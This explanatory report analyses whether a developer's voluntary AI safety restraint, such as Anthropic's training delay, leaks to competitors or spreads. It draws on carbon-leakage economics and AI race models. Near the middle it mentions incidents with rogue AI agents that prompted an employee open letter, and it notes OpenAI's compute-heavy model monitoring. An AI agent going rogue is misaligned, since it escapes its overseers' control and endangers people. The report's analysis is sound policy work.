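# Does One AI Developer's Voluntary Safety Restraint Spread to Competitors or Shift Activity to Them?

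## What counts as restraint, leakage and spread

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes limit themselves for safety when no law requires it. They may refuse a use, withhold a model, pause training or pay for extra safeguards. This report calls all of these restraint. Competitors may copy the limit, ignore it, or take over the work the first company gave up. Climate economists have studied the same problem for over thirty years, because when one country cuts its greenhouse gas emissions alone, part of them may reappear abroad.

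Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Nobody else is obliged to wait. Customers who want a stronger model sooner can buy from OpenAI or Google, other companies can rent the chips Anthropic would have rented, and researchers who want to work on the largest training runs can change employer. If enough of this activity moves, AI development as a whole will hardly slow, and Anthropic will have weakened its competitive position for little benefit.

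Competitors might also slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic study of two firms that choose how fast to develop, starts from two possibilities: each firm may expect that if it slows down, its rival will press ahead, but rivals that both want to avoid disaster can end up slowing down together.

### Carbon leakage

Carbon leakage is the increase in emissions abroad that follows a climate measure at home. Pirlot (2024), in *Carbon Leakage and International Climate Change Law*, describes two main channels. In the first, a country's carbon price makes its steel, for example, more expensive, so foreign mills that don't pay the carbon price sell more and emit more. In the second, the country burns less coal, which lowers the world price of coal a little and encourages buyers elsewhere to burn more.

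The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate science panel, expressed leakage as a ratio, which economists call the leakage rate:

L = rise elsewhere ÷ first mover's cut

The first mover is whoever accepts the limit before its competitors do. When it cuts one unit, the total falls by 1 − L, where L is the share of the cut that others undo. At L = 0.3, the total falls by 0.7 units, and at L = 1 it doesn't fall at all. Above 1, as Pirlot notes, the measure does harm, because emissions abroad rise by more than emissions at home fall.

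The leakage rate can also be negative. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, treat leakage as any change in outside emissions that a climate policy induces, up or down. Their main example of a decrease is when firms under a carbon price develop cleaner methods and firms elsewhere adopt them. UN-REDD's *Leakage*, a glossary entry from the UN's forest programme, instead calls leakage "positive" when good practices catch on outside a project's area. Economists call this negative leakage, and theirs is the convention to keep in mind.

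Spread is narrower, because it requires others to adopt the restraint itself, and to do so because the first mover did. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an AI race in which one lab's decision to hold back leads its rivals to slow down too, but by less. This is negative leakage, because the rivals are responding to a changed race and have not adopted a limit. It would be spread if they had adopted the same limit because the first lab did, and dilution if they had adopted a weaker version.

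Legal scholars call spread "policy diffusion". In *Carbon Leakage Versus Policy Diffusion*, Farber (2013) weighed it against leakage and argued that climate action in some places makes action elsewhere more likely, because it builds confidence between governments and lets them test policies before a global agreement.

Leakage can cancel one participant's restraint, but it cannot push total activity above a cap that covers everyone. The European Union's emissions trading system, for example, limits the total number of permits. When one member country makes an extra effort to cut emissions, factories in another can use the permits it no longer needs, which economists call the waterbed effect. (The EU has since added a reserve that takes some permits out of circulation, which weakens the effect.) AI development has no such cap. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House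 Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no limit on speed.

### Four kinds of restraint

What can leak depends on what the developer gives up. The simplest kind of restraint is refusing a use. For example, a developer declines to sell its model for mass surveillance and loses that customer's money. The customer can take the same request to a competitor. Nearly all of the refused work may move if the competitor's model is good enough, but almost none will if no other model can do the job. Other customers may move towards the developer that refused. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, noted that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts after it turned down demands from the Pentagon. Downloads are evidence about what a refusal costs the company, but not about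 who ended up doing the refused work.

A developer that delays or limits a release can still use the model internally, so it keeps most of its technical lead. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) gave examples from both OpenAI and Anthropic, such as releasing models to select partners first. The developer mainly risks losing customers and the investors who watch customer numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer that delays for extra testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

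Slowing or pausing training puts more at risk, because the developer could lose its technical lead and, with it, the staff and investors who want to be with the leader. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 is an example (Fortune, 2026). Whether a pause frees computing power for rivals depends on what the lab does with its chips. In Gan's model, a lab divides its computing power between serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety, and can move chips from one use to another. A lab that pauses can therefore keep using all its chips. But if it cancels leases or orders while chips are scarce, others will probably take most of them, much as in the waterbed effect.

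The size of the lead also limits how long a lone pause can last before others catch up. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China.

The fourth kind is a costly safeguard or outside scrutiny, where the developer keeps training and selling models but at a higher cost. According to the website SmarterX, OpenAI's expanded monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. Customers may leave if this makes the product slower or more expensive. Outside scrutiny uses less computing power but gives outsiders access to the company's affairs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer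 with access close to an employee's. He made the commitment without waiting for competitors, hoping to encourage a "race to the top", the company's name for competition that pushes developers to match one another's safety practices.

Some restraints fit more than one of these kinds. Lotz reported that Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. The wait delays the model's release inside the company in order to slow development.

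### When rivals carry more risk

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm to the climate wherever it is emitted, but the harm from AI activity can vary by developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that a model's usefulness for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer puts in place and how the developer tests them. The leakage rate alone therefore cannot show whether a restraint made anyone safer. Even for carbon, the IPCC (2007) cautioned that this simple ratio leaves out much of the range of spill-over effects.

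The following bookkeeping is an addition made here and comes from no published model. Let r be the risk of one unit of the activity in a rival's hands, relative to its risk in the first mover's. The leakage rate multiplied by r is the risk-weighted leakage. For each unit that the first mover gives up,

net fall in risk = 1 − rL + any reduction others make by copying

Suppose a developer gives up 100 units of some activity and 40 of them move to a rival, so L = 0.4. The developer's own risk is 1 per unit, and this example ignores copying for now.

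| Rival's relative risk (r) | Risk the developer removes | Risk the rival adds | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| 2.5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 120 | +20 |

The restraint helps in the first two rows and does net harm in the last, although the leakage rate is the same in every row. The break-even value of r is 1 ÷ L, which is 2.5 here. If a tenth of the activity moved, the rival would have to be more than ten times as risky for the restraint to do net harm.

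Copying can reverse the result. If the rival in the last row adopts part of the restraint and gives up seven units of its own, each carrying a risk of 3, the copying removes 21 and turns a rise of 20 into a fall of 1. Each unit a careless rival gives up reduces risk more than a unit given up by a careful one, but the careless rival is presumably harder to persuade.

Anthropic made this kind of argument about its own conduct in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the terms above, rL would have to exceed 1 by more than copying could offset. Anthropic gave no number for r or L, and added that the situation had not yet arisen. GovAI's *Anthropic’s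 RSP v3.0* explains that a company that falls behind also loses some of its ability to do safety research, which would be a further loss on top of rL.

The sum depends on r, which nobody has measured, and a developer that would rather not hold back has an interest in believing that its rivals are reckless. The result also depends on the units, especially for training. In Gan's calibration, a lab that halves the share of its computing power spent on capability research, from 50% to 25%, stretches an 18-month period of rapid progress to only about 22 months, partly because its total computing power keeps growing. The cut looks large in chips but modest in months of delay, so anyone estimating L for a training pause has to state which unit they are using.

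### What would have happened anyway

A rival that grows after a competitor's restraint may have been growing already. IPBES's *leakage effect*, which reproduces a definition from a 2014 IPCC report, therefore measures the first mover's cut "relative to a baseline" and counts only "induced changes" elsewhere as leakage. InforMEA's *Leakage* similarly defines leakage from emission-cutting projects under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, as a change outside the project that is "measurable and attributable" to it.

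The numerator and denominator of the ratio both need this correction. Suppose the rival in the example handled 200 units before the restraint and 260 after it. That is a rise of 60, but if the rival would have reached 220 anyway, leakage is 40. If the first mover would also have dropped 20 of its 100 units anyway because it was short of chips, the restraint cut only 80. L then rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and the break-even r falls from 2.5 to 2. If the rival's r is 2.2, this second correction alone changes the assessment of the restraint from helpful to harmful.

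Courts have considered the claim that if one party holds back from an activity, others will do it anyway. In a 2019 case over a proposed coal mine near Gloucester in Australia, one argument for the mine was that mining would otherwise move to countries with lower environmental standards, which could even raise global emissions. Pirlot reports that the argument failed. She also describes the Urgenda case in the Netherlands, in which the government defended a modest climate target partly by pointing to leakage. In 2018 the Court of Appeal of The Hague found that the state had not substantiated its claim that leakage would occur.

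AI developers can reason in the same way when they justify going ahead. Anthropic's policy allows for "marginal risk analysis", in which the company argues that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other companies' systems unavoidably pose. If it relies on that argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and protections. This is less than the Dutch court required, because describing where competitors stand today does not establish what they would do if Anthropic stopped.

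Spread must be identified with the same care, because two companies can take the same step for a common reason. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced training pauses in late summer 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry attributed both pauses to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that more than 1,100 employees of four AI companies had signed after a series of incidents with rogue AI agents. If the letter or the incidents prompted both pauses, neither company copied the other.

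A developer's stated aim of influencing competitors also doesn't show that it succeeded. Anthropic (2026), for instance, has described its policy as an example others might draw on. Better evidence would be a competitor that names the first developer as its reason for restraint, or one that adopts an unusual detail of the original policy without having faced the same incident. Conditional commitments, in which a developer promises to hold back if named others do the same, could make such influence easier to see. Anthropic has written down something close to this, saying that if all competitors with comparable models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay its own models until it does.

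Finding no leakage can also mislead. Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *Global Spillovers of Carbon Taxes* notes that emissions are difficult to track across borders, and AI developers publish nothing comparable to national emission inventories. Pirlot adds that past climate policies may have been too weak to cause much leakage, so finding little of it under them is weak evidence about stricter policies. The same problem applies to a two-week training pause. Few customers will change supplier in two weeks, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what they would do in a two-year pause.

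Researchers estimate what would have happened without the restraint in different ways. Formal models simulate the same world with and without it, so their results depend on assumptions about how rivals respond. In laboratory experiments, researchers can randomly assign groups to play with or without someone who moves first. Studies of real carbon prices compare firms and regions under a policy with others outside it. For AI developers, the evidence consists mostly of case histories, which have no comparison group, so conclusions rest on dates, documents and the participants' own explanations.

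## Economic models of one-sided emission cuts

Economists often study leakage by modeling two countries, having one cut its emissions, and solving for the other's response. The result depends on which mechanisms the model includes. Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues (2018), in *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation*, collected the mechanisms proposed in earlier work and found that some raise emissions abroad and others lower them.

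### How a cut reaches other countries

Pirlot notes that when a carbon price makes domestic steel mills lose market share, existing foreign mills may produce more, or the domestic companies may move their own plants and capital abroad. Moving takes longer because it requires building a new plant, but it is also harder to undo.

Leakage occurs through cheaper fuel even between countries that don't trade steel with each other. Governments do little about this channel. Free permits and charges on imports protect domestic firms from foreign competitors but don't address fuel prices. Pirlot attributes this partly to the many factors that influence those prices and partly to the fact that cheaper fuel abroad doesn't directly threaten domestic businesses.

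Cleaner technology usually works in the other direction, since firms elsewhere may adopt better batteries or more efficient furnaces simply to save money.

### Cheaper fuel for everyone else

A full derivation of the fuel-price channel needs two elasticities, which measure how strongly buyers and producers react to prices. If the price falls by 1%, countries other than the first mover buy e_d percent more fuel and producers supply e_s percent less.

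Let the world use Q units of fuel, of which the first mover buys a share s. It now cuts its use by C units and stays at the lower level. The price falls by some fraction p, and two things follow:

- The other countries start with (1 − s)Q units, so they buy (1 − s)Q × e_d × p more.
- Producers supply Q × e_s × p less.

Every unit that the first mover gives up must either go to another buyer or stay in the ground, so C is the sum of these two amounts. Dividing the other countries' extra purchases by C gives the leakage rate, and Q and p cancel:

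L = (1 − s)e_d ÷ (e_s + (1 − s)e_d)

Suppose the world uses 100 units of fuel, the first mover buys 10 of them, and e_d is 0.5. The first mover then cuts its use by one unit. If e_s is 1, the price falls by about 0.7%, the others buy 0.31 units more, and producers leave 0.69 units in the ground. If e_s is 0.25, producers cut output less for a given fall in price, so the price falls by about 1.4% and the others buy 0.64 units more. If supply is fixed, the others buy the whole unit that the first mover gave up.

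| Supply elasticity (e_s) | L if the first mover has 10% of demand | L if it has 50% of demand |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0 (fixed supply) | 1 | 1 |

A small first mover leaks more than a large one, because more of the world's buyers are outside its policy. But however small the first mover is, L cannot rise above e_d ÷ (e_s + e_d), which is one third when e_s is 1. A small country's cut is therefore still worth making in this model, although it reduces the world total only slightly.

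Scarcity matters much more. When producers can't adjust their output, as with AI chips during a shortage, even a buyer with half the market changes only who gets the input by buying less, not how much is used. Demand that responds strongly to price has a similar effect. If e_d were 2 instead of 0.5, L would be 0.64 for the small first mover even with a supply elasticity of 1.

L never exceeds 1 through this channel. The others buy more only because the price is lower, and if they bought more than the first mover gave up, the price would rise again.

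Gerlagh and Kuik (2007), in *Carbon Leakage with International Technology Spillovers*, derive the same formula from a model of firms that use fuel to make goods. Their version splits e_d into two responses to cheaper fuel: people buy more energy-intensive goods because those goods become cheaper, and firms use more fuel in place of labour and equipment. Fuel is usually a small share of costs, so most of e_d comes from firms switching to fuel.

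### Lost customers

Gerlagh and Kuik also built a rival model, in which energy-intensive goods trade freely but each country has its own fuel supply. In the notation above, its leakage rate is

L = (1 − s)e_s ÷ ((1 − s)e_s + e_d)

With s at 0.1 and e_d at 0.5, this gives leakage of 0.64 when e_s is 1, 0.31 when e_s is 0.25, and zero when supply is fixed. The first two figures happen to be those of the fuel-price model in reverse order. The order reverses because foreign mills can take over the lost steel production only if they can get more fuel. If their local supply is fixed, they can't emit more, however many customers come to them. A scarce input therefore increases leakage when everyone buys it in one market, but limits leakage when each country has to rely on its own supply.

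To find out which channel matters more, Gerlagh and Kuik collected 17 leakage estimates from large computer simulations of the world economy (computable general equilibrium models). Leakage was lower in the simulations that assumed a more elastic fuel supply, as the fuel-price model predicts. It was higher where buyers switched easily between domestic and foreign energy-intensive goods, so competition for customers also played some part. Gerlagh and Kuik then ran one simulation 100 times with different elasticities, and leakage was again lower when fuel supply was more elastic. These results are good evidence about what drives the simulations but weaker evidence about real economies, because modellers choose the elasticities.

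L can exceed 1 when producers lose customers to foreign competitors, but not when cheaper fuel is the only cause of leakage. Gerlagh and Kuik describe a simulation by the economist Mustafa Babiker in which buyers don't care where energy-intensive goods come from. Nearly all production of these goods then moves abroad, and if the foreign plants use energy less efficiently, total emissions rise.

### Why others may cut less

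Leakage can occur without trade. In 1991 the economist Michael Hoel published a model in which the only link between two countries is the pollution they share. *Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003) describes the model.

Each country chooses its own emission cut, q_i. It benefits from the total cut, q, but pays only for its own. The model assumes that each further tonne a country cuts costs it more than the last, and that each further tonne cut anywhere in the world benefits it less than the last. A country that cares only about itself stops cutting when its benefit from one more tonne equals the cost. If another country cuts more, the next tonne is worth less to the first country, so it stops sooner.

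If B is the benefit and C the cost, a country changes its own cut by B″ ÷ (C″ − B″) for each extra unit the other country cuts. B″ is negative and C″ is positive, so the result lies between −1 and 0, which means the country offsets some of the other's extra cut but never all of it.

In an invented example with two countries, each gets a benefit of 3q − q²/2 from their total cut q and pays q_i²/2 for its own cut. Acting alone, each country cuts 1 unit and has a net benefit of 3.5. If one commits to cutting 1.2 units regardless of what the other does, the other's best response is to cut 0.9. The total rises from 2 to 2.1, because the second country's smaller cut offsets half of the first's extra cut. The first country's net benefit falls to about 3.38, while the second's rises to 3.69.

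Moving first can do more damage if the two countries later negotiate. Before either moved, they could have agreed to cut 1.2 units each, giving each a net benefit of 3.6, compared with 3.5 without a deal. Once the first mover has unconditionally promised to cut 1.2 units, the other country has no reason to accept 3.6, because it gets 3.69 by refusing to sign. The first mover can still secure a deal by offering to cut more than the other country, for example 1.28 units against 1.12, but its own net benefit would then be only 3.50, less than under the equal deal. If the talks fail, the two countries cut a total of 2.1 units, instead of the 2.4 they could have agreed to if the first mover had saved its cut for the negotiations.

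Hoel reached a similar conclusion. In Brandt's summary, a unilateral cut at best lowers total emissions by less than the cut itself, and at worst raises them. Hoel wrote that it "might not be particularly sensible" for environmental groups to press their government to cut emissions alone.

*Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information* (Konrad and Thum, 2014) found that when countries don't know each other's costs, a country that commits to high cuts in advance also makes an agreement less likely, because it leaves less for the agreement to achieve. In the invented example, too, a deal on equal cuts would have raised the two countries' combined benefit by 0.2 before the first mover committed, but by only about 0.14 afterwards.

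These results need some strong assumptions:

- The benefit of further cuts must fall as the total grows. If every tonne did the same harm regardless of the total, B″ would be zero and the other country wouldn't change its cut at all.
- The other country must learn nothing from the first mover about how costly or useful the cuts are.
- Technology must stay the same, so that one country's cut doesn't make the other's cheaper.
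- The other country must care only about its own costs and benefits, so a good example has no effect on it.

Hoel exempted the first mover from the last assumption and gave it an additional motive for cutting emissions, which the model doesn't explain. Brandt objects that, in this model, a purely self-interested country would never move first if it understood how others would respond.

Brandt therefore changed the assumption about learning. Suppose that cutting emissions costs about the same everywhere, and that one country pays to study the cost and finds that it is low. A report wouldn't convince other countries, because they know it wants them to cut more. But it can show that it believes its own finding by making a large cut itself, and the others then cut more too. Brandt found that this works best when costs are closely related across countries and the first country to cut has good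 information.

However, the country that moves first is likely to be the one that is most optimistic about how others will respond. On average it will be disappointed, even if moving first does have some influence. Brandt compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it.

Trade can also weaken Hoel's result. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, divide a country's response to cuts elsewhere into three parts: free-riding, the effect of changed prices, and the effect of changed income. If those cuts make the country richer, it may want a cleaner environment and tighten its own policy. Whether it emits more or less depends on the relative sizes of the three parts.

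*International Pollution Problems* (Zagonari, 1998) revisits Hoel's case of environmental groups that push one country to act alone. It assumes that the two economies affect each other only through the pollutant, so it leaves out the market channels through which a cut can shift emissions abroad or help reduce them.

### Clean-up that draws resources away from others

*Negative Leakage* (Fullerton, Karney and Baylis, 2011) showed that mobile capital can flow into a country with a carbon price as well as out of it. People usually expect mobile capital to make leakage worse, because investors can leave the country that has the carbon price.

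Fullerton and colleagues model two sectors, which can stand for two countries, that share a fixed total amount of capital. When one sector's carbon tax goes up, its product becomes more expensive, so consumers buy more from the other sector, whose emissions rise. But the taxed sector also has to cut its own emissions. A power company, for instance, may replace coal with wind turbines, which take a lot of capital for the electricity they produce. If that capital comes from the other sector, the other sector shrinks and emits less. They call this the abatement resource effect.

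For a small tax rise, the percentage change in the other sector's emissions is

a × c × (σ_U − σ_Y) × percentage rise in the tax

Here a is the taxed sector's share of all capital, and c is carbon's share of that sector's costs. σ_U measures how easily consumers switch between the two products, and σ_Y measures how easily the taxed firms replace carbon with capital. Everything outside the bracket is positive, so leakage is negative whenever the taxed firms can replace carbon more easily than consumers can switch products.

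Fullerton and colleagues calculated the effects of a 10% tax increase, with a and c both set to 0.5. When consumers switched easily (σ_U = 1.5) and firms couldn't switch to cleaner production at all, the other sector's emissions rose by about 4%. When consumers switched reluctantly (σ_U = 0.5) and firms switched to cleaner production easily (σ_Y = 2), those emissions fell by about 4%. Negative leakage is plausible for electricity, since people need it and there are several ways to generate it, but unlikely for steel that buyers can order equally well from another country.

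The effect disappears if capital can't move or firms can't change how much carbon they use per unit of output. The model also leaves out the world fuel market, so it doesn't count leakage caused by cheaper fuel. A negative result in the model therefore doesn't mean total leakage would be negative. In the journal version, Baylis, Fullerton and Karney (2014) present the effect as an addition to those economists already knew.

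Elliott and Fullerton tested the idea in a full simulation with many countries and goods, and confirmed that the outcome depends on how easily consumers switch goods compared with how easily firms replace carbon. Earlier simulations of this kind had estimated leakage at 15–25% of the original cut. A simulation that didn't let capital move to firms that need it to reduce emissions would overstate leakage.

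### Technology that others adopt

Hoel later qualified his own result in *Unilateral Emission Reductions and Cross-Country Technology Spillovers*, written with Golombek. In their model, countries invest in research that makes emission cuts cheaper, and the results cross borders. A country that cuts more does more research, which also lowers costs for other countries. This gives the others a reason to cut more, alongside their original reason to cut less. Golombek and Hoel conclude that emissions elsewhere need not rise.

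That conclusion depends on how freely the technology spreads between countries. Di Maria and van der Werf (2006), in *Carbon Leakage Revisited*, point out that Golombek and Hoel assume research lowers the cost of cutting emissions and reaches other countries for free, so their model has a built-in force against leakage. In Di Maria and van der Werf's own model, inventors pursue the most profitable research, which may or may not help the climate.

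One model has two identical countries, one of which caps its emissions. Inventors sell machine designs in both countries, some for machines that work with energy and others for machines that work with labour. If inventors can't choose which kind to develop, the country without a cap makes more energy-intensive goods for export and its emissions always rise, which is called leakage. If they can choose, the cap has two opposing effects on their choice. Energy becomes scarcer and more valuable, which makes energy machines more attractive to develop. But there is less energy for those machines to run on, so the market for them is smaller.

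Which of these wins depends on how easily the economy replaces energy with labour. Di Maria and van der Werf measure this with an elasticity, σ:

| Elasticity (σ) | What inventors do after the cap | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Turn towards energy machines | Positive, but lower than if they couldn't choose |
| 1 | Keep the same mix | Positive, and the same as if they couldn't choose |
| Between 1 and 2 | Turn towards labour machines | Positive, but lower |
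| 2 | Turn towards labour machines | Zero |
| Above 2 | Turn towards labour machines | Negative |

When energy and labour are poor substitutes, leakage falls as inventors turn towards energy machines. Better energy machines let the uncapped country meet its needs with less energy, which frees workers for other production. If energy and labour are good substitutes, better labour machines draw workers away from energy production directly.

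Leakage turns negative only if σ is above 2, and Di Maria and van der Werf do not settle whether it is. They argue that it could be high, because firms can replace fossil energy with other energy more easily than they can do without energy. The model also applies to the long run, when new inventions have had time to spread, and assumes that both countries respect patents. In related work they describe, Di Maria and Sjak Smulders assumed that poorer countries did not protect patents. Inventors then designed only for the rich countries, so the technology suited poorer countries badly and emissions there could rise.

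Gerlagh and Kuik add technology to the fuel-price model. When fuel becomes expensive, firms can use less of it by rearranging what they already have or by adopting new technology. γ is the share of the saving that comes from new technology, which they assume other countries can use freely. Leakage falls as γ rises. With a supply elasticity of 2 and their cautious values for demand, leakage becomes negative once γ passes 0.28.

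The required γ also depends on the elasticity of supply. It is a little over one half at an elasticity of 1 and about 2, which is impossible, at 0.25. At 0.1, Gerlagh and Kuik calculate that it would have to be more than 5. If producers keep selling the same amount of fuel, someone will burn it, however efficient everyone's equipment is.

They then added shared technology to a large simulation of the Kyoto Protocol. In the simulation, rich countries with targets under the treaty, except those of the former Soviet Union, cut their emissions in 2010, and emissions in developing countries changed in response. Without shared technology, the leakage rate was 13.8% when the United States and Australia took part and 16.8% when they stayed out, which fits the prediction that smaller groups leak more. Leakage fell as γ increased, turning negative at a γ between 0.2 and 0.3. China and India accounted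 for about half of the original leakage and responded more strongly than average to the new technology. The journal version, *Spill or leak?* (2014), also reports negative leakage at moderate levels of spillover.

In the simulation, new technology had no effect on leakage if it stayed in the country that developed it. Leakage fell furthest when technology flowed only from rich countries to poorer ones, although the direction mattered less than whether technology flowed at all.

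The exact threshold is less certain. Gerlagh and Kuik list a fuel supply elasticity of 0.6 for this simulation. At that value, their simple formula would require γ to be close to 1, several times what the simulation needed. Shared technology lowers leakage in both the formula and the simulation, but neither provides evidence of how much technology countries actually share.

The size of the cut can also determine which channel has the larger effect. *A Good Opening*, a study of unilateral action by the rich countries of the OECD, found that moderate targets led them to invest in cleaner technology, which other countries then adopted, reducing their emissions too. Under a more ambitious target, such as halving emissions from their 2005 level by 2050, the technology still spread, but fuel prices fell enough to outweigh its effect on other countries' emissions.

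## Models of AI races with one careful developer

Unlike in the carbon models, much of the reward in an AI race may go to whoever finishes first, and a disaster caused by one developer hurts all of them. Several models include both features. In some of them, rivals slow down too when one developer becomes more careful, and in others they overtake it.

### Spending a lead on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0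 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can set its safety level as high as its lead divided by e without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and an e of 0.5, it chooses s = 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. The second team could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but it would gain no more from that than from letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), so it stays behind.

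Now suppose the leader raises its safety to 0.8, hoping to halve the risk of disaster from 40% to 20%. The second team can then win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning this way is worth almost 0.5 to the second team, compared with 0.4 if the leader wins, so it overtakes. The risk of disaster rises to about 50%.

If nobody knows who is ahead, one team's extra care can instead lead the other to take more care. For example, two teams with e = 1 and capabilities equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 both choose s = 0.5. If one visibly commits to 0.7, the other's best choice rises to about 0.62, because it is now more likely to win and so has more to lose from its own disaster. The risk falls from 50% to about 34%. Armstrong and colleagues didn't work out this case, but it follows from their assumptions. They found that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's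 capability, including their own. For these two teams, full information raises the risk from 50% to 67%.

### When the most reckless developer sets the risk

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), developers choose how far to loosen the restrictions on their technology. Looser restrictions make it stronger, but also more likely to cross an unknown threshold beyond which everyone suffers a catastrophe. A developer with looseness x wins with probability x^α divided by the sum of all developers' x^α. The exponent α measures how decisive a small advantage is. With two developers, the one whose restrictions are 10% looser wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% when α is 30. Each developer's payoff is −1 in a catastrophe, 0 if it survives without winning, and π if it wins.

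The risk of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions any developer adopts. A developer that is stricter than a rival therefore lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, where no developer gains by changing only its own choice, all are equally loose. How loose they can remain depends only on the developer that values winning most, even if the others worry far more about a catastrophe.

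Polborn mainly studies developers that choose at the same time. The table applies the same formulas to the case where one developer commits first and its rival sees the commitment. It sets α at 3 and π at 0.1, and measures looseness by the resulting risk of catastrophe.

| First mover commits to | Rival's best reply | Risk of catastrophe | First mover's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
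| 20% | 20% | 20% | −0.160 | −0.160 |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | −0.055 | −0.055 |
| 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| 3.3% | 4.9% | 4.9% | −0.026 | +0.023 |
| 1% | 2.2% | 2.2% | −0.013 | +0.067 |

Two developers can get stuck at 20%, because neither gains by tightening alone. If one commits to 10%, the other matches it exactly, as it would any commitment down to 6.7%. Below that, the rival follows only part of the way, which is dilution. A first mover that commits to 3.3% makes everyone safer but is worse off than at 6.7%, while its rival does better.

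At 1% the first mover is better off again, because its rival can win easily without taking much risk. This result depends on the prize having a fixed value. A rival that also earned more from a more capable model would have a reason to keep its safety standards looser.

The rival has to see the cut and believe it. If the first mover went from 6.7% to 3.3% in secret, the risk would stay at 6.7% and its own payoff would fall to −0.056. The rival's willingness to match also depends heavily on α, which measures how decisive an advantage is. With α at 30 instead of 3, the rival stops matching at a 42% risk of catastrophe.

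### Racing because the others are racing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays the result. When the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though each firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI is negative.

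In an account by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. In the same model, however, if one firm can convincingly commit to investing more in safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off.

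*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that players race however large the catastrophe would be. The winner and loser both suffer it, so it doesn't affect how a player compares going first with coming second. But this holds only if the player's own decision hardly changes the risk. In Polborn's model, the least careful developer knows that taking even less care makes a catastrophe more likely, so a greater fear of catastrophe makes it more careful.

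These models also give different results for what happens when a careful developer leaves the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that risk rises with the number of firms, because an industry with the same total resources puts more of them into speed when they are split among more firms. A departure should therefore reduce risk in this model, even if the remaining firms take over the departing firm's resources. In Polborn's earlier model, risk is highest with two competitors. With α at 3 and π at 0.1, the risk is 4.5% with five developers, 6.1% with three and 6.7% with two, because a small advantage is less likely to beat many rivals than one. If one of three developers leaves, the risk rises slightly. If one of two leaves, the remaining developer has no rival and can choose a much higher level of safety.

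### A follower with little to lose

A rival's distance behind the leader can matter as much as the number of rivals. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states that gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Both states lose 1 in a disaster. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is again enmity. A state that reaches the highest of three knowledge levels can deploy safely.

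A leader that waits gives the follower time to catch up. If enmity is moderate, or if the follower's technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning, the follower doesn't deploy until it has caught up, so a smaller gap means more risk. If enmity is high and the follower's technology is good enough to win, the follower deploys early, before it understands the dangers. Catching up makes such a follower more cautious, because it can get the same performance more safely. The leader's pause may reduce the risk in this case, provided the follower doesn't deploy during the pause.

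Sharing safety research can also backfire in the model. In one example with e at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if it carries a disaster risk below about 17%. Above about 20%, they can both hold back until the follower catches up, and then deploy only the weaker version. A safety improvement that lowers the risk of a single deployment from 21% to 16% can therefore raise the overall risk, although a large enough improvement still lowers it. Cleaner technology reduced leakage in the carbon models, but a moderate improvement in AI safety may lead rivals to take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

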